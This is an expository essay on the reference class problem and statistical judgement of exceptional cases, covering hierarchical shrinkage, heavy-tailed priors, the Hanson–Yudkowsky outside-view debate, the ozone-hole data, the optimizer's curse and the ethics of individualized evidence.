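In 1866 the English logician John Venn pointed out that every person or event belongs to an indefinite number of classes. An insurer could group a fifty-year-old Englishman who has tuberculosis with other Englishmen, other fifty-year-olds or other tuberculosis patients, and each class would give a different chance of his living to 61. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrowing by age gives a different class from narrowing by illness, and the class that matches the man in every respect contains only him.

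In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the problem affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief as well as those who define probability as a frequency. People in the first group still have to decide which past cases should guide their beliefs.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, 10 of whom paid. Ten spectators were Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three spectators were Canadians, and 2 of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if he counts as a spectator, 90% if he counts as a Scout and 67% if he counts as a Canadian.

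The numbers show that Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert present this as a case that the data cannot resolve. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must have been both a Scout and a Canadian, as Alfred is. If 20 spectators had paid, the numbers would not show whether he was one of them. Several classes together can provide more information than any one of them, so a judge should not start by discarding all but one.

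### Using several classes at once

A hierarchical model avoids a choice between a broad class and a narrow one by shrinking the narrow class's average towards the broad one's:

class estimate = overall average + v × (class average − overall average), where v = t² / (t² + d²/k)

Here t is the standard deviation of the true averages of narrow classes, d is the standard deviation of scores within a class, and k is the number of past cases in the class.

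Suppose papers in a field have an average quality of 100, and an editor is judging one that combines two distant subjects. Past papers of that kind scored 112 on average. True quality within a class and the noise in each score both have a standard deviation of 15, as in the earlier examples, so d is 21.2. If t is 5, a new paper of this kind that scores 145 gets these estimates:

| Past papers of this kind | Estimated class average | Estimate for the new paper |
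|---|---|---|
| 4 | 102.2 | 124.5 |
| 18 | 106.0 | 126.0 |
| 450 | 111.5 | 128.3 |

An editor who used only the average for the whole field would estimate 122.5, and one who fully trusted the class average of 112 would estimate 128.5. The hierarchical model's estimate moves from the first figure towards the second as the class gains cases. The model also gives the paper's own score slightly more weight when the class has few past cases (52% with four, compared with 50% with 450), because the class average is then less reliable. Calibration with an offset for each source of forecasting questions follows the same principle.

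For classes that overlap, as Scouts and Canadians do, Roth and Tolbert recommend multicalibration, which makes a model's predictions right on average in many classes at once. Whenever the predictions for a class are too high or too low, the developer corrects them, and each correction reduces the model's squared error. If two models still disagree, the developer can collect the cases where one model's prediction is much higher than the other's. At least one model must be wrong about that group, so the developer checks how often the event happened and corrects whichever is wrong. In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 data points would be enough to bring two reasonably good models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

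That result is strong for ordinary cases, but if exceptional cases are 1 in 1,000, all of them could fall in the remaining 5%. The method also needs classes that are large enough to check. Roth and Tolbert accept that it cannot determine the right probability for a single individual.

### The dispute over the outside view

Some cases seem to have no reference class. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about how to judge them, using two terms from the psychology of planning. An outside view predicts a case from the statistics of similar cases, and an inside view predicts it from the details of the case.

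In an early exchange in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), Yudkowsky argued that an outside view of when advanced AI will arrive is impossible, because the method needs past cases that nearly repeat one another. He added that someone who has to invent a reference class will be influenced by the answer they already have in mind. Hanson replied that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

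*Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) uses past cases to forecast the future of AI. From four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, Hanson estimated that after the next jump the economy would take between a week and a month to double, and that no single AI in a basement would take over the world. He expected critics to make excuses for treating AI as an exception, and recommended "a wary open mind".

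Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), in which Plato argues that because waking follows sleep, life must follow death. His opponent asks why life should resemble sleep more than a candle, which burns out and does not relight. The opponent also points out that engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon without any earlier landings to count, by calculating how parts they understood well would behave together.

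Hanson objected in *Parsing The Parable* (2008) that he had never claimed an outside view always wins. He added that uncertainty weakens inside views too, because a forecaster who knows little about a process has to guess which of its details matter.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky gave the name "reference class tennis" to arguments where each side picks the class that suits it. For example, he could class self-improving AI with the origin of life and conclude that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look far too cautious. He proposed relying on past cases when the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. A student who planned to finish three assignments about ten days early, but finished each a day or two before the deadline, will probably do the same with the next one. The step from farming to AI fails that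 test. Hanson replied in the comments that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum and that he had never tried to end the discussion.

Yudkowsky's test fits the hierarchical model. The less a new case resembles the old ones, the less weight their average deserves, and four jumps in growth are too few to show how much such jumps vary. Hanson is right that a poor reference class does not make detailed reasoning reliable, but his own record on AI illustrates the danger of trusting a class too much. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because innovation usually comes in many small steps. That now looks much too long, since AI systems already solve famous open problems in mathematics. This progress does not settle whether one system could suddenly overtake all the others, the main point of the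 2008 dispute.

*Model combination and adjustment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, endorses the modest remedy of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" and comparing the answers from several reference classes.

### How common exceptional cases are

Even in the right class, the estimate for an extreme case depends on how common extreme true levels are under the prior. For example, if true levels follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the shrinkage formula halves every observation. An observation of 6 then gives an estimate of 3.

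Now replace that bell curve with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. It has a similar shape in the middle but much heavier tails, which means that values far from the average are much more common. To find the estimate, a judge averages all possible true levels θ, weighting each by its prior probability and by the probability of the noise needed to produce a 6:

estimate = ∫ θ p(θ) e^(−(6 − θ)²/2) dθ ÷ ∫ p(θ) e^(−(6 − θ)²/2) dθ, where p(θ) is proportional to 1/(3 + θ²)²

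The result is 5.3. The t distribution also has a larger standard deviation, 1.73, so a fair comparison includes a bell curve that is equally wide:

| Observation | Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | Bell curve, standard deviation 1.73 | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

Widening the bell curve reduces shrinkage by the same proportion for every observation. The t distribution shrinks moderate observations more than the wide bell curve does, and extreme ones much less.

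An observation of 6 could come from a very high true level or from a lower one plus a lot of luck. Under the narrow bell curve, a true level of 6 is about 730,000 times rarer than a level of 3, while noise of 3 is only 90 times rarer than no noise, so luck is the better explanation. Under the t distribution, a level of 6 is only about 11 times rarer than a level of 3, so a true level near 6 is the better explanation.

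*Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces this idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and Dennis Lindley in 1968. In 1973 Philip Dawid worked out conditions under which a judge's estimate ends up ignoring whichever source conflicts with the rest. A review by O'Hagan and Pericchi, *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, warns that the proofs do not cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. Gagnon has since studied the approach in models that predict an outcome from several variables (*Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression*).

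Assuming heavy tails means making a factual claim about how common extreme cases are in the class. The narrow bell curve implies that about one case in a billion has a true level above 6, while the t distribution implies about one in 200. A judge that assumes heavy tails only to be kind to outliers may get their base rate wrong. Past cases can show which distribution is more realistic, but the judge needs a great many of them because extreme cases are rare.

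Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, tried several priors on the 1970 batting averages that Efron and Morris had used. One was the Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails than the t distribution above. These are the results for the four players with the best starts:

| Player | First 45 times at bat | Estimate with bell curve | Estimate with Cauchy | Rest of season |
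|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .314 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .301 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .282 | .291 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .282 | .222 |

The Cauchy prior improved the estimates for Clemente and Robinson and worsened them for Howard and Johnstone. Pericchi and Perez report that sensible heavy-tailed priors reduced the total squared error for the 18 players. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they already knew how the season had ended and that Clemente's estimate was the one to protect.

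They also prove that a heavy-tailed prior gives the same estimates as a bell-curve prior combined with a larger penalty for errors about cases far from the average. Two judges can therefore treat an outlier the same way for different reasons, one because she thinks outliers are common and the other because she thinks misjudging them is worse. Only the first reason can be checked against past cases.

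### Limiting how far an estimate can move

If the heaviness of the tails is unknown, a judge can instead limit how far shrinkage moves an estimate. Efron and Morris did this with the batting averages and called it limited translation.

With the narrow bell curve and a limit of 1, an observation of 6 gives an estimate of 5 instead of 3. If the bell curve is correct, the limit raises the average squared error only from 0.50 to 0.53, compared with 1.00 for a judge that uses each observation as its estimate. Shrinkage with the limit therefore keeps about 94% of the benefit of shrinkage without it. For a case whose true level is 6, the limit reduces the expected squared error from 9.25 to about 2.

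In the baseball example, full shrinkage moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard deviations of the noise, while the tighter limit allowed 0.68. Efron and Morris calculated that full shrinkage could raise the expected squared error for a single player to as much as 4.60 times its value without shrinkage. The limit reduced this worst case to 1.52 times, and they expected it to keep 80% of the overall benefit.

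The limit cannot tell an exceptional player from a lucky one, or either of them from a recording error.

### Extreme readings that may be errors

When strong evidence conflicts with the record of similar cases, either one may be misleading. *It's not "prior-data conflict"* discusses the "Mississippi miracle", the large improvement in school results that followed an education policy in Mississippi. People who doubt the policy treat it as a random draw from past school interventions, while people who are confident in it rely on a model of how the data arose, and either assumption could be wrong.

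Heavy tails in the noise have the opposite effect to heavy tails in the prior. If true levels follow the narrow bell curve but errors follow the t distribution, an observation of 6 gives an estimate of only 0.7, because a large error is the more likely explanation. If both have the same heavy tails, the average estimate is 3, but true levels near 0 and near 6 are both more probable than 3. Because the average describes neither possibility, a judge should report both and look for evidence that distinguishes them.

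Scientists faced this problem when the ozone hole appeared over Antarctica. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey announced the hole in *Nature* in May 1985. Their ground instruments at Halley Bay showed that average October ozone had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but according to popular legend, its software automatically deleted the low values.

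Richard McPeters of NASA later explained that the software flagged readings below 180 units, a level lower than anybody had reliably reported before 1983, but did not delete them. In 1984 the satellite team noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings for October 1983. The team compared them with reports from a ground station at the South Pole, which gave values of about 300 but turned out to be wrong. Despite the mismatch, the team concluded that the satellite's low values were real, and it had submitted a paper to a conference when the British results came out.

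In an invented example, a single low reading from an instrument is much more likely to be a glitch than a real drop, so flagging it is sensible. Hundreds of low readings over one region in one month rule out scattered glitches, but not a fault that affects the instrument whenever the sun is low. More readings from the same instrument would share that fault, so only a different instrument can help tell it from a real drop.

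Suppose the odds of a real drop against such a fault are 1 to 4 at this stage. If the South Pole reports are nine times more likely under a fault, the odds fall to 1 to 36, or about 3%. If the long record from Halley Bay is 100 times more likely under a real drop, the odds rise to 100 to 36, or about 74%. If the South Pole reports then turn out to be wrong, they no longer count, and the odds become 100 to 4, or about 96%.

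Because the software kept the flagged readings, scientists could return to them and map the hole. Deleting them would have removed every reading that contradicted the prior, making it impossible to correct. An AI judge can likewise send an improbable case to a person with the evidence, and keep its score rather than change it to a more typical one.

### When one success pays for many failures

The right decision can depend on more than an accurate estimate. Suppose a funder can support one more researcher, and ability in the population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. One candidate has a long record, with a score of 126 and noise of 5. Another has a short record, with a score of 140 and noise of 15. Shrinking the scores toward the population mean gives estimates of 123.4 and 120, so the first candidate is probably better. But the second has about a 0.9% chance of having a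 true ability of 145 or more, compared with about 3 in a million for the first.

A funder who wants reliable work should choose the first candidate, while one who cares only about breakthroughs, and thinks they come from people above 145, should choose the second. The judge can use the same estimates for both funders, as long as it reports the uncertainty as well as the average. The second funder favours the more uncertain candidate for the chance of a breakthrough, which differs from an exploration bonus, where uncertain candidates get extra credit for what an employer can learn from them.

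More generally, it is worth accepting a case if

chance of being exceptional > loss from a failure ÷ (gain from a success + loss from a failure)

If a breakthrough gains 200 times what a failure loses, the threshold is about 0.5%, and the second candidate passes. An exam board can't justify leniency this way, because a grade is supposed to measure what a student can do, and one student's brilliance doesn't make another student's wrong top grade accurate.

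An AI judge also needs to be tested differently when some cases matter much more than others. Höltgen shows that people can use probabilities to predict how well their decisions will turn out overall only if those probabilities are calibrated within groups of cases that matter equally. A funder should therefore check the forecasts for potential breakthroughs separately, because good calibration on thousands of routine applications could hide a large error in those forecasts.

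### Reviewing in two stages

More evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. Suppose accepting a case gains 5 units if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so accepting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 17%. Suppose also that a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 100, like the sign in the first example of base rates. If a case starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance, a positive result raises it to only 9%, so a single test can't change the verdict and has no value by itself. Once a case is at 9%, a second independent test could raise the chance to 91% and reverse the verdict. That second test is worth about 0.22 units on average, even though it will usually be negative.

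Reviewing in two stages, with a quick and lenient first stage, can find most exceptional cases with much less work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are exceptional. A quick check that passes 95% of exceptional cases and 5% of ordinary ones would send about 5,090 to the second stage. If careful reviewers then accept 90% of the exceptional cases and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, they end up with about 86 exceptional cases and 5 ordinary ones, after reviewing about a twentieth of all cases.

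A strict first stage would lose much of this benefit. If it passed only half of the exceptional cases, the second stage could find at most 50. A reviewer can check for such losses by sending a random sample of early rejections to the second stage, but the sample must be very large when exceptional cases are rare. In the example, a sample of 1,000 rejected cases would have only about a 5% chance of including an exceptional one.

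The second stage also has to add new evidence. A second language model that reads the same summary may repeat the first one's mistakes. Work samples, replications and interviews are better because they can show that the first assessment was wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (James Smith and Robert Winkler, 2006) describes a problem with searching many candidates for exceptional cases. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably too high, because a candidate is more likely to rank first when its value has been overestimated. If 100 projects have a true value of 0 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking project will appear to be worth about 2.5, and a funder who keeps choosing projects this way will repeatedly get less than expected.

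Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates before comparing them. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) discusses the surprising Bayesian result that a judge with the right prior needs no further correction for having picked the best of many. He stresses that a real prior must be what the judge would bet on before seeing the data, and that later data cannot change it. A judge who relaxes the prior after noticing a promising candidate can no longer rely on this result.

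A heavy-tailed prior helps real outliers only in a class that contains enough of them. If the tails are too heavy for the class, the judge will again overestimate the highest cases. Suppose 1,000 cases have true levels and noise that both follow the narrow bell curve. The highest observation will be about 4.6 on average, and the true level behind it about 2.3, as the basic formula estimates. A judge that wrongly uses the t distribution as its prior will estimate about 3.7.

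### Cranks and gaming

Editors and funders also object that there are many cranks for every neglected genius. If 1 in 1,000 papers that claim to overturn physics is right, and a quick check passes half of the right ones and 1% of the others, fewer than 5% of the papers that pass will be right. This is a good reason not to accept such papers on a first reading, but a weaker reason not to check them at all, because some checks take little effort. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof regardless of who wrote it or how confident they sound.

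Applicants can also learn which signs a judge rewards. If 5% of ordinary applicants learn to imitate a sign that used to appear in 0.5% of them, its likelihood ratio drops from 100 to about 9, and the chance that an applicant who shows it is exceptional drops from 9% to about 0.9%. Judges have to measure likelihood ratios again after applicants have had time to adapt, and should prefer evidence that is hard to imitate, such as work done under supervision.

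Choosing candidates for their chance of being exceptional also gives an applicant with a long, mediocre record a reason to hide it. She could leave most of it out to make her ability seem uncertain and her promise greater. The judge should therefore distinguish gaps an applicant could easily have filled from gaps she could not help. An experienced applicant's omission of her record is probably some evidence against her, while a newcomer has no long record to show.

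### Whether people are owed individual judgement

So far, the right weight has depended on accuracy and the harm mistakes cause. Some philosophers think people are also owed a judgement based on evidence about them individually, even when statistics about their group would be just as accurate. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) is a well-known defence of individual evidence. In her main example, a cab forces a driver off the road, and 60% of the cabs in town that night belong to the Red Cab company. This makes it more likely than not that one of the company's cabs did it, but most people would hesitate to hold the company liable on that basis.

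According to Thomson, individual evidence has an appropriate causal connection to the fact in question. If a witness saw a red cab, the cab's colour helped to cause the testimony. The company's market share has no such connection to the accident. On this account, a teacher's observations of a pupil are individual evidence because the pupil's ability helped to produce them, but the results of earlier pupils at her school are not, even if they predict her results well.

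In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that this contrast is less sharp than it looks. A court trusts a witness because witnesses in similar conditions have usually been right, which is also a statistic about a class. In Bar-Hillel's cab problem, for example, the witness's 80% accuracy comes from past cases, just as the share of blue cabs does. A judge who refused to generalise could not interpret any evidence, and ignoring an accurate base rate harms the people affected by the extra mistakes.

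David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) defend a version of the distinction in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the fact had been different. They think this matters in law mainly because of incentives. If a court convicts people because of their group's record, an individual gains little by obeying the law. The same reasoning applies to a pupil whose grade is limited by her school's past results, since working harder cannot raise it above that limit.

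Many real complaints about stereotyping do not require a choice between accuracy and fairness. Roth and Tolbert recount how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, but all of them wore uniforms and Franklin did not. She relied on the base rate when she could see much better evidence.

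The moral claim to individual assessment is strongest where a judge can impose a burden on somebody, as a court or an exam board does. It is weaker for a funder choosing between ideas, since no applicant has a right to a grant, and it does not apply to forecasting a storm. Even where it applies, it does not require a judge to take every exceptional-looking result at face value. A pupil with a right to individual assessment may have scored well by luck, and a second test would respect that right better than relying on either her school's average or her first score.
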